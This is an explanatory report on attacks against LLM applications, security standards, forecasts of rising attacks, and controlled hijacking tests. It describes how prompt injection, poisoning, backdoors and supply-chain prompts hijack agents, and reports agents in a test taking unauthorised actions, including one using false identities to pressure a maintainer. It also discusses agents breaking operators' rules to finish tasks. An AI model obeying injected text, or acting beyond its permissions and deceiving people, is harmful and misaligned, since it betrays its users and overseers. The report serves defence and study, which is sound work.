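# Security Standards for Large Language Models and the Expected Rise of Targeted Attacks

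## Attacks on language models, security standards, and how pace is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that produces text, often including code or commands, in response to input. Most people use LLMs through LLM applications, which are software that passes inputs to an LLM and uses its outputs, such as support chatbots and document summarisers. An agent is an LLM application that can act through tools, for example by sending messages, running code or changing files. Security agencies and analysts widely expect attacks on these systems to increase as the systems spread, and they expect security standards, the published requirements and guidance for protecting such systems, to arrive late. Whether the evidence supports these expectations depends a good deal on what counts as an attack, as a standard and as late.

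### How attackers reach an email assistant

A company might give its staff an email assistant that only reads the inbox and writes a summary each morning. At this stage the assistant is an LLM application but not an agent. If the company later lets it answer routine mail and forward documents to colleagues, it becomes an agent, and a mistake can send a contract to the wrong person rather than just spoil a summary.

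For each request, the assistant's software assembles one long text containing the company's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and any emails the task requires. The LLM receives this text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token until it has written a reply or a command. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can label the emails as material rather than instructions, but the LLM receives the label only as more tokens in the same text.

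Prompt injection is input that makes an LLM act against its operator's intentions. In the direct form, the user types it. In the indirect form, an attacker hides it in content the model will read, and the user does nothing wrong. For example, an assistant summarising a stranger's email may carry out an instruction written in it. These attacks can also spread. In the Morris II demonstration, described in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, a malicious email entered the database that an email assistant drew on when writing. The assistant then produced new emails containing the same instruction, along with sensitive information.

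Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but an LLM receives instructions and data together. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists partial remedies, including software that tries to spot injections and training that ranks instructions above anything in the data. It concludes that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. The NCSC prefers to describe the LLM as a "confusable deputy", a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. For example, an attacker without access to a company's mailbox could trick an assistant that has it. If nobody can rule out such tricks,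 security depends on how much the LLM is allowed to do. American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies have accordingly advised organisations against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

Other attacks work without manipulating the conversation. Data poisoning corrupts the model's training data. If the company trains its assistant further on old correspondence, an outsider who gets enough messages into that archive can introduce harmful behavior, possibly behavior that appears only after a particular phrase (a backdoor). In model extraction, an attacker asks a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers.

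An attacker who steals access credentials does not need to trick the model either. The assistant holds keys and tokens for the mail server, the calendar and the LLM provider's paid service, and a thief who copies them can use those services directly. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises organisations to catalogue every such key, service account and token before an incident occurs. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes a recent case, but it is an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by an identity-security company, so the details call for some caution. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys to outside AI providers had leaked. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. Only the account holder could cancel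 a leaked key, through the provider that had issued it.

Supply-chain compromise means tampering with a component that a company gets from elsewhere, such as the model itself, a dataset or a plug-in. In July 2025, according to Help Net Security, an update to the coding assistant Amazon Q contained a prompt instructing the agent to delete files and shut down AWS servers. AWS issued a patch two days later. Because the prompt arrived through the supply chain and then worked, or would have worked, as an injection, a tally by type of attack could count the event under either heading or both.

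### Attacks on LLMs, attacks with LLMs, and uninstructed agents

A criminal who uses an LLM to write a phishing email is attacking a person, not the LLM. Both this and attacks on LLMs are loosely called "AI attacks", and some statistics combine them. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the roles of AI in a security incident into victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. Only the first concerns attacks on LLMs. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), also from NIST, makes nearly the same distinction in grammatical terms, with AI as the object of a cybersecurity incident and the subject of an "AI-induced" one.

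The line between attacks on AI and misuse of AI is not always clear. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack on AI, but they classify distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as misuse when someone uses it to make an uncensored copy. Technically, this is very close to model extraction. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, instead divides AI incidents into intentional and unintentional, and counts both extraction and data poisoning as intentional.

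Some incidents have no attacker. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute set AI agents a cybersecurity exercise and found unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source repository and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale.

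On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies call an event of this kind an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write in place of AI; the order gives it the same scope as the statutory term AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

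In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has put on the task, or human oversight of it. The National Law Review explains that "uninstructed" excludes anything directed by the operator or by "any adversarial source", so the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection, or by a deliberately backdoored model, as instructed. Suppose the email assistant forwards a confidential contract to an outside address. The outbox would look the same whether this was an attack or a control incident. It is an attack on an LLM application if the assistant was following a hidden instruction in a stranger's email, and a control incident if it worked out for itself that forwarding the contract would finish the job sooner and broke the company's rules to do so.

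Under the practices, operators should give each agent only the access its task needs and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. They should monitor the model, the surrounding software, the host machine and the network, and place "canaries" that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. After an incident, they should shut the agent down, preserve the evidence, and rebuild from a verified state before any restart. They should then notify those affected, meet their legal reporting duties, and voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the document is intended for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly before deployment and with reduced safeguards. ExecutiveGov says the content draws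 on SP 800-61, NIST's general guidance on incident response, and on the agency's experience of testing frontier models. The allied advice against broad access for agents came earlier, so the National Law Review overstates the document's novelty when it calls it the first government effort on the risks of agents.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection. He also objects that the document addresses laboratories, although by his count about half of the roughly 30 cases they disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. NIST's other plans partly address the first objection. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a revised SP 800-61, with a Part A on cybersecurity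 incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse and malfunction. Prompt injection would belong in Part A, which has not yet been written.

A practical objection that is harder to answer, from the article that Lebanon24 summarises, is that investigators usually do not know in the first hours why an agent acted. They have its identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. Early reports will therefore misclassify some attacks as control incidents, and some control incidents as attacks.

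### Vulnerability, attack, incident

The assistant in the example can act on text in incoming mail and send documents without asking anyone. This flaw is a vulnerability, whether or not anyone ever exploits it. Sending an email written to exploit it is an attack, even if the attack fails. An incident occurs only when harm or a breach of a security rule follows, as when the assistant sends the contract outside the organization.

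A targeted attack is aimed at a chosen organisation, person or model, such as an email written for a particular company's finance director. An instruction planted on a public web page for any agent that reads it is opportunistic, even if it does more damage. The attacker's aim is often hard to determine afterwards, so the number of targeted attacks is much less certain than the total number of attacks.

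Published records follow these distinctions unevenly. Vulnerabilities are recorded in the CVE list, the public international register of disclosed software flaws, usually with a label from CWE, a catalogue of types of weakness. A CVE record is not evidence of an attack. Help Net Security lists GeminiJack, in which instructions planted in shared documents could make Google's workplace search leak data, among proof-of-concept scenarios. Google changed the product, and the case should be classed as a vulnerability unless there is evidence of a victim. Definitions of "incident" also vary. The working definition that Raunak and Cihon borrow from a CISA playbook includes events that only "imminently" jeopardise a system, while the October practices class comparable close calls separately as near-misses, so two agencies could report different totals for the same month.

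### What counts as a security standard

The term "security standard" covers documents that carry very different weight. Community lists carry the least. Practitioners agree on the main risks and publish them, as OWASP does in its list, which ranks prompt injection first. Public bodies also issue voluntary guidance, which nobody is obliged to follow, such as the October practices and NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI. That catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), was first published in January 2024 and later finalised. It is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary to build on. A control overlay, of the kind NIST is preparing for AI, selects security controls from an existing catalogue and adapts them to one type of system.

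Recognised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draft formal standards and vote on them. Some of these standards set requirements that an auditor can check. Harmonised standards carry the most legal weight. A European standards body writes them at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. A company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

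Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight as it is used. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile adds AI-specific priorities to its general cybersecurity framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the profile as a benchmark of due care. The National Law Review predicts the same for the October practices. These are forecasts about how courts and regulators will behave, not evidence that the guidance already has legal force.

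The number of security documents is a poor measure of protection because they rely on one another. For example, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the guidance refers readers to NIST's catalogue of attacks, OWASP, and MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI.

### Lag, coverage, uptake and effect

"Keeping pace" can mean four different things, and a standard may do well on one and badly on the rest.

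- **Lag** is how late a standard comes, measured from the point when an attack became publicly known to the point when a standard addressed it. Both ends involve a choice. An analyst who stops the clock at NIST's guidelines of January 2024 gets a shorter lag than one who waits for the final version of 2025.
- **Coverage** is the range of threats that a standard addresses. The October practices leave prompt injection out of their central definition, although the limits on access that they recommend would also reduce the damage from an injected agent.
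- **Uptake** is who follows the standard. An organisation that says it follows a standard may have done no more than read it.
- **Effect** is whether attacks, or successful ones, fall because of it. This is the hardest to establish, since organisations that follow standards were probably more careful to begin with.

### How many systems there are to attack

Judging how attacks will rise requires some idea of how fast the number of targets is growing, which the available figures measure only indirectly. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, about 18% reported using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The question covers AI in general, so some of those firms may not use LLMs, and a firm that goes from one chatbot to twenty agents still counts once. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That figure is self-reported, a year old, and counts the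 users of a single product.

Adoption grew faster in state governments. According to Help Net Security, 82% of 51 state and territorial officers said employees used generative AI in daily work in a 2025 survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, up from 53% a year before. An officer could truthfully answer yes if only a handful of staff used a chatbot, and the survey results do not include the number of systems in use. Taken at face value, the government figure grew by 55% in a year and the Census figure by 22% in eight months. Neither figure measures growth in deployed LLM applications, for which no good count exists.

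### Why raw counts mislead

The number of flaws on record is the product of four quantities:

recorded flaws = systems deployed × flaws per system × share found × share reported

Only the second concerns how safe each system is. Suppose that in one year the number of systems doubles and researchers, now more numerous and better equipped, find twice the share of the flaws.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
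| Systems deployed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flaws per system | 10 | 10 |
| Share found | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those reported | 40% | 40% |
| Recorded flaws | 200 | 800 |

The number of records has quadrupled, although each system is exactly as safe as before. The count can also fall while systems become less safe. If flaws per system had doubled to 20, but companies had become more reluctant to report and disclosed only 10% of the flaws they found, the total would have fallen to 100 with everything else at its Year 1 level.

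Because the quantities multiply, an analyst can divide out the known ones. If records rose sixfold while the number of systems and the share of flaws found each doubled and the share reported stayed the same, flaws per system would have risen by a factor of 1.5, which would be real evidence that security had declined. In practice, the share found and the share reported are mostly guesswork. In vulnerability databases, one record normally covers a flaw in a product however many customers have installed it, so "systems deployed" has to mean distinct products, and ten thousand new customers for the same email assistant should not raise the count.

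The same calculation applies to incidents, with incidents per system as the second factor, and the share of incidents found is probably low. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not detect prompt injections, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST (2026), drawing on three earlier workshops and a literature review, found repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment. As this monitoring improves, the number of known incidents will rise.

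The share of incidents reported depends on rules and habits. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formal notification to a designated authority. An incident that companies discuss only among themselves may never enter an official total. According to The Vanguard USA, a bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If it passed, official counts could jump the following year with no increase in attacks.

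## Forecasts of rising attacks and the reasoning behind them

Most forecasts of rising attacks on LLMs rest on the same argument. As more organisations use LLM applications, attackers have more targets. As those applications become agents with access to mailboxes, payments and code, each successful attack becomes more profitable. Because attackers seek profit, they will put more effort into attacking LLMs.

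The first two premises are fairly safe to assume, even though nobody has a good count of deployed applications. The conclusion also requires that the extra gain exceed what the attack costs. Whether it does depends a good deal on the kind of attack.

### The attacker's calculation

For an attacker who wants money, the sum is:

expected profit = reachable targets × success rate × value per success − cost

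Growth in use can by itself make a mass attack profitable, as an example with invented numbers shows. A criminal hides an instruction on web pages, hoping that personal assistants will read it and send back something the criminal can sell. The attack costs $3,000 to set up, works on 0.1% of the users whose assistants the criminal can reach, and brings in $5 each time it works. Each reachable user is therefore worth half a cent on average, and the attack makes a profit only above 600,000 reachable users. With 300,000 the criminal loses $1,500, and with 1.2 million the criminal makes $3,000.

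Now suppose the criminal instead studies one company and writes an email for its AI assistant to read. The preparation costs $15,000 and gives a 10% chance of obtaining documents worth $200,000. The expected gain is $20,000 and the expected profit is $5,000, regardless of how many other companies use such assistants.

This targeted attack is unprofitable if a success is worth less than $150,000. An assistant that can only summarise mail may be worth very little to an attacker. Once the company lets it forward documents, the value of a success can exceed $150,000 even with no new users. Permissions may therefore matter more than adoption for targeted attacks. Changing one number at a time shows how the profit from each of the two attacks changes.

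| Change from the starting numbers | Users a mass attack needs to break even | Expected profit from a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | $5,000 |
| The number of users doubles | 600,000 | $5,000 |
| A success is worth twice as much | 300,000 | $25,000 |
| The success rate halves | 1,200,000 | −$5,000 |
| The cost falls to a tenth | 60,000 | $18,500 |

Doubling the number of users does not change the mass attacker's threshold but makes it easier to reach. It also increases the number of companies that might be worth a targeted attack, so adoption still affects the total. Halving the success rate makes the targeted attack lose money, so a security control could deter this attacker without stopping every injection.

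Advice from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) fits the emphasis on permissions. It tells software managers to treat as a "no-go zone" any workflow in which an agent can access sensitive data, take in untrusted content and communicate externally. Removing any one of these capabilities lowers either an attack's chance of success or the value of a successful attack.

### What the economics of older attacks suggests

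Economists of computer security asked similar questions about earlier technologies, and their work gives the forecasters mixed support.

The best case for expecting a rise comes from Apple's Macs, which malware writers largely ignored in the early 2000s. O'Donnell (2008), then at the security company Cloudmark, used game theory to predict when that would change. A 2012 press article carried by MacSurfer sets out his reasoning. He assumed that other computers ran antivirus software that caught 80% of new malware, and that Macs ran none. If f is the share of computers that are not Macs and v is the value of a compromised computer, attackers should turn to Macs when

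(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v

The value v cancels out and f comes to about 83%, so Macs should become worth attacking once their market share reaches 16 or 17%.

O'Donnell had put the threshold for mass attacks on Macs at a 16% market share. Mass attacks such as the Flashback trojan arrived when Apple had only 11% of the market, according to Sparrowvsrevolution's post on the technology site Slashdot, *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*. O'Donnell explained that he had probably underestimated the effectiveness of Windows antivirus software, which made unprotected Macs more attractive by comparison. A threshold of 11% in his equation implies a detection rate of about 88%. That rate is plausible, but adjusting it afterwards could explain almost any wrong forecast.

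The market share was also uncertain. Engadget (2011) cited web-traffic figures that put Macs at between 11.7% and 17.6% in the US, Canada and several European countries in February 2011, so Macs may have been closer to the predicted threshold when the attacks came than the headline figure suggests. Counts of the attacks were poor too. USENIX's *Musings*, a column from an association of computing professionals, mentions a Symantec researcher whose large dataset contained little Mac malware, but also few Macs with the protection software installed.

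If attackers of LLMs behave in the same way, they compare LLM applications with other targets. Attacks may stay rare while ordinary phishing pays better, then rise quickly once it doesn't. In that case, a quiet period is weak evidence that LLM applications are secure, and extrapolating from it would miss the rise. The analogy is limited because O'Donnell gave every compromised computer the same value, while an agent that can make payments is worth far more to a thief than one that only drafts text.

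In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2010) took up these differences in value by comparing scalable attacks, whose cost hardly grows with the number of people attacked, with targeted attacks, which require work on each victim. In one documented spam campaign, the sender distributed 350 million emails and took in $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, an attacker who spent the same money on an hour of minimum-wage work per victim would reach 386 people, while the spammer's reach was about 900,000 times greater.

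A better success rate can't make up that difference. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% fell for personalised ones, which is only 4.5 times as many. The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth much more than average. In the invented example, the targeted attack earns an expected $20,000 per target and the mass attack earns half a cent, a ratio of four million. The higher success rate accounts for a factor of 100, and the higher value of each victim accounts for the remaining factor of 40,000.

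According to the abstract of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, targeting works only if value is concentrated in a few victims and the attacker can see who they are. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. This concentration helps a targeted attacker, but it also means that the attacker ignores nearly everyone. Value is probably just as concentrated among LLM applications, because a few agents control large payments or valuable code while most do minor chores. That value is less visible, however, because an outsider can see that a company has a support chatbot but often can't see which internal systems the chatbot can reach.

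*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) quantifies how hard it is for attackers to find worthwhile targets. If d is the share of targets worth attacking and T is the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to make money, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about T/d times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and one attack in 20 must succeed, T/d is 500. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

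Adoption therefore also matters to the argument for targeted attacks. Suppose the spread of agents with wide permissions raised the share of companies worth attacking from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The attacker would then need a sign only five times more common among those companies than among others, which is a weaker signal than a mammogram gives. Whether a company is worth attacking depends on its agents' permissions, but attackers waste less effort on the wrong companies when more companies are worth attacking.

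Florêncio and Herley gave a broader reason for doubt in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011): most internet users neglect basic precautions and still come to no obvious harm. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An attack can therefore work in one case but lose money at scale. The same may be true of many attacks that researchers demonstrate on LLM applications. If attackers have to rewrite an injection for each company's tools and permissions, a convincing demonstration on one assistant is poor evidence that criminals will use it on thousands.

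The attacker must also turn access into money. Herley's later paper describes how banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves with plenty of stolen passwords run short of "mules", the people who pass the money on irreversibly. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. A thief needs a buyer for a stolen contract but can use or resell stolen keys to AI services at once, as the unauthorised charges in the OpenCode case suggest. On this reasoning, financially motivated attacks should rise first where thieves can immediately use what they steal.

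There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these sceptical papers. They deal with criminals who want money, but a spy who wants a government's correspondence doesn't have to sell it. The ways of making money they describe can also change. Herley mentioned ransomware, which works best on people without good backups, as one possible strategy. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey, corporate security chiefs ranked ransomware as their greatest concern.

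The cost of studying each victim could fall as well. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judges that attackers are almost certainly already using AI to research their victims. In the invented example, cutting the cost of a targeted attack from $15,000 to $1,500 would make it worth attacking any company where a success brought in more than $15,000. Work that Herley considered unavoidably manual would begin to scale, and attacks on LLMs could rise even if nobody deployed any more of them.

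### What the British assessment predicts

The NCSC's assessment, published in May 2025, has a more explicit method than the other institutional forecasts. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. They express each judgement in fixed phrases, such as "highly likely" or "almost certainly", that stand for ranges of probability on a government scale. Readers can therefore tell how confident the analysts were, though they can't check the classified intelligence.

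Most of the NCSC document concerns attackers who use AI, for example to find software flaws faster. Only one of its main judgements is about attacks on AI, namely that the growing use of AI in British technology, particularly in critical infrastructure, almost certainly gives adversaries more to attack. The NCSC adds that adversaries will "almost certainly exploit this additional threat vector", and names direct and indirect prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks as methods that already work.

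The forecast runs "to 2027", which could mean the beginning or the end of the year. It is also very easy to satisfy because it includes no number of attacks, rate of growth or minimum damage. A single confirmed case of a hostile actor getting into a company's systems through its AI would arguably be enough. The forecast would be equally right if such cases rose from two a year to three or to two thousand. It therefore supports the claim that attackers will try to exploit LLMs, but gives almost no indication of how fast the attacks will multiply.

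### Gartner's predictions

Gartner gives numerical forecasts, which the NCSC does not. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) reported a Gartner prediction about breaches through agents. Gartner (2025) then made a prediction about improper cross-border data transfers. Its 2026 predictions covered incident response work in March (Gartner, 2026), incident rates for individual applications in April, and agents again in June (Gartner, 2026). A promotional page for Gartner's *Predicts 2026* also includes a claim about the cost of abuse.

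| Made | Claim | Due | What a scorer would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Abuse of AI agents, by outsiders or malicious insiders, lies behind 25% of enterprise breaches | 2028 | What counts as abuse of an agent |
| February 2025 | Improper use of generative AI across borders causes over 40% of AI-related data breaches | 2027 | Which breaches are AI-related |
| March 2026 | Custom-built AI applications take up half of enterprises' incident response effort | 2028 | How to measure effort |
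| April 2026 | 25% of enterprise generative AI applications have five or more minor security incidents a year, against 9% in 2025 | 2028 | What "minor" means |
| April 2026 | 15% have at least one major incident a year, against 3% in 2025 | 2029 | What "major" means |
| June 2026 | 25% of breaches come through "agent-based attack surfaces", because of poor machine identities and weak policy controls | 2028 | Whether the agent must be the cause or only part of the route |
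| *Predicts 2026* | Abuse of task-driven agents costs four times as much as abuse of multi-agent systems | 2027 | Whose costs to include |

The April predictions are the most useful because they give a starting figure as well as a final one. They imply fast growth, about 41% a year for the rise from 9% to 25% over three years and about 50% a year for the rise from 3% to 15% over four. These figures are shares of applications, so they leave out any growth in the number of applications. If that number also tripled by 2028, the number of applications with five or more minor incidents would rise more than eightfold. Gartner is in effect predicting that the typical LLM application will become less safe, or at least that its owners will notice more incidents.

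Gartner attributes the rise largely to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools and data. MCP's designers put ease of connection ahead of security, and Gartner sensibly expects this to lead to mistakes. However, the release doesn't define "minor" or "major" or explain where the 9% and 3% came from, so an auditor in 2028 could not repeat the measurement. Not all of the incidents are attacks, because Gartner also counts errors in ordinary use and data that an AI discloses when it "tries to be helpful".

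Gartner has reworded its forecast that a quarter of breaches will involve agents. The proportion and the year, 2028, are unchanged, but the original version covered breaches involving the abuse of agents, while the June 2026 version covers breaches caused by poor machine identities. If a thief copied a badly protected key belonging to a company's agent and used it to download customer records, without ever sending the agent a message, the breach would fit the June 2026 version. A scorer using the original could reasonably say that nobody had abused an agent. If an employee tricked a properly secured agent into revealing salaries, the breach would fit the original version better. The result in 2028 may therefore depend on which version the scorer uses.

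The March forecast can be roughly checked against the other two. If breaches through agents make up a quarter of all breaches and take up half of the response effort, each one must take three times as much work as an ordinary breach. That is conceivable, because investigators have less practice with AI systems. But the comparison doesn't show that either forecast is right, and the two categories only partly overlap. Many custom-built AI applications are not agents, and response teams deal with much besides breaches.

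Two of the predictions have little to do with rising attacks. The one about borders concerns misuse, and Gartner describes many of the transfers as unintended. The claim about costs gives a four-to-one ratio between two kinds of agent, which could hold even if abuse of both declined, although the promotional page introduces it under a heading about a coming "spike" in abuse of agents.

Gartner does not depend on selling firewalls, but it does sell research and advice, and its April release directs clients to its own guidance on MCP. This is reason to ask for the method behind the numbers, though not to assume they are wrong. Similar figures have a poor track record. In a review of cybercrime research, Herley reported that widely circulated loss estimates rested on bad statistics and were off by orders of magnitude.

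### The survey behind the 87% figure

Many articles about attacks on LLMs repeat a figure from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consulting company Accenture. The report states that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as "the fastest-growing cyber risk" of 2025, but the survey did not ask them which risk was growing fastest.

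The survey asked respondents whether they thought each of seven risks had "increased, decreased or stayed the same" over the past year. For AI vulnerabilities, 87% said increased, compared with 77% for fraud and phishing, 65% for supply-chain disruption, 58% for the exploitation of software flaws and 54% for ransomware. More people saw an increase in AI vulnerabilities than in any other risk on the list, but the answers don't measure the size of the increase. Respondents also didn't have to say which risk was growing fastest. At least 64% must have said that both AI vulnerabilities and fraud had increased, and their answers don't show which of the two they thought was growing faster.

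The figure has changed again as others have repeated it. In its press release, the World Economic Forum says that 87% "experienced" rising AI-related vulnerabilities, which sounds like a count of events rather than opinions. Collard (2026), in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, adds that the vulnerabilities included prompt injection, although the survey question didn't mention it. Collard works for KnowBe4, which sells security training.

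The survey is a respectable sample of informed opinion. It ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025, and the World Economic Forum kept 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. The chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second among the risks that concerned them most. But the security officers, who deal with attacks more directly, left AI out of their top three, which were ransomware, supply-chain disruption and the exploitation of software flaws.

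Many respondents may not have had attacks on AI in mind. When chief executives were asked which security issue in generative AI worried them most, 30% picked leaks of personal data, 28% picked the growing abilities of attackers, and only 15% picked the technical security of the AI systems themselves. The share of organisations with a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment also rose from 37% to 64% in a year, and organisations that start checking will find vulnerabilities that were already there.

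The 87% figure describes the past. For the year ahead, 94% of the survey's respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity. The World Economic Forum counts better defences among those changes, so the forecast could come true even if attacks on LLMs fell.

### Predictions that have fallen due

Most of these forecasts cover periods that have not yet ended. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. That period ended in January 2026, but the prediction concerned attacks made with AI, so even if it was clearly correct, it would not be evidence about attacks on LLMs.

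SC Media UK's *LLM Predictions* includes two forecasts for 2025 about attacks on LLM systems, both from companies that sell security products. Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint expected attackers to make their first attempts to manipulate the private data that LLMs draw on, for example by planting misleading emails or documents. Lebin Cheng of Imperva, a Thales company, expected at least one highly publicised API-related security breach of an LLM application. APIs are the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

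Rapp predicted only an attempt, so one planted email in 2025 would confirm his prediction if it came from a genuine attacker rather than a researcher giving a demonstration. The malicious prompt in the Amazon Q update of July 2025 comes close, because someone planted text for an agent to act on. But the prompt arrived in the software itself, and Rapp was talking about a customer's private data, so on a strict reading this case does not confirm his prediction. The prediction is also hard to refute, because a failed attempt to mislead an email assistant may go unnoticed.

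Cheng's prediction is more demanding, but "related to APIs" is a loose condition because nearly every LLM application communicates through them. Suppose thieves stole the access tokens that connect a sales chatbot to its customers' databases. A generous scorer would count this as a hit because the thieves used an API, while a stricter one would object that they broke into the databases and never touched the LLM. "Highly publicised" is also vague. The Amazon Q case drew press coverage, but it involved tampering with an update, which is a different kind of breach from the one Cheng described, and it doesn't settle his prediction.

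O'Donnell's forecast about Macs is easier to judge than either of these because he published his threshold and the assumptions behind it. When the attacks came early, critics could see how far off he was and which assumption to question. A comparable forecast for LLMs would specify a population, such as firms in a regular national survey, and the share of them that will confirm a loss from prompt injection by a given date. It would also have to include how many of those firms were looking for such attacks, because otherwise better monitoring alone could make the forecast come true.

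## Controlled tests of how easily models and agents are attacked

An attacker's profit depends partly on how often an attack works. To measure this, researchers build a simulated workplace, attack the agent inside it and count the successes. In 2026, success rates in such controlled tests ranged from 0% to more than 94%. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from what the testers counted and how hard they tried.

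### How a test works

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, published a set of tests that follow the usual design. The tests, described in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, build on AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a workplace chat and a bank. Each setting has tools the agent can use.

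In each scenario, the tester gives the agent a legitimate task and hides an instruction in the data the agent will read. For instance, the email assistant might have to summarise the morning's messages, one of which tells it to send a login code to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the code. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

Attacks counted in a single success rate can differ greatly in harm. CAISI examined five attack goals separately, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. The ransom attack succeeded less often than average, but getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked, and such a program can enable many other attacks.

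### Why the number of tries matters

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try has a chance p of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% over 10 attempts and about 87% over 100. A developer may therefore report a 2% success rate for a single attempt while a critic reports 87% for the same model over 100 attempts.

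Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance of success per attempt in half of the scenarios and never works in the other half. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only about 49% of them.

Published results look more like this second case. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan worked 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within 10 tries and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. When CAISI made each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent tries would have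 raised it to nearly 100%. The formula is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the attacks.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of known attacks against every model. It is cheap and repeatable, but developers can train their models to resist known attacks, and real attackers can invent new ones. In an adaptive test, attackers study how a particular model responds and revise their attacks.

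CAISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor. In AgentDojo's office setting, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model, and the strongest of them worked 81% of the time. A buyer who saw only the result for existing attacks would have greatly underestimated how often skilled attackers could succeed.

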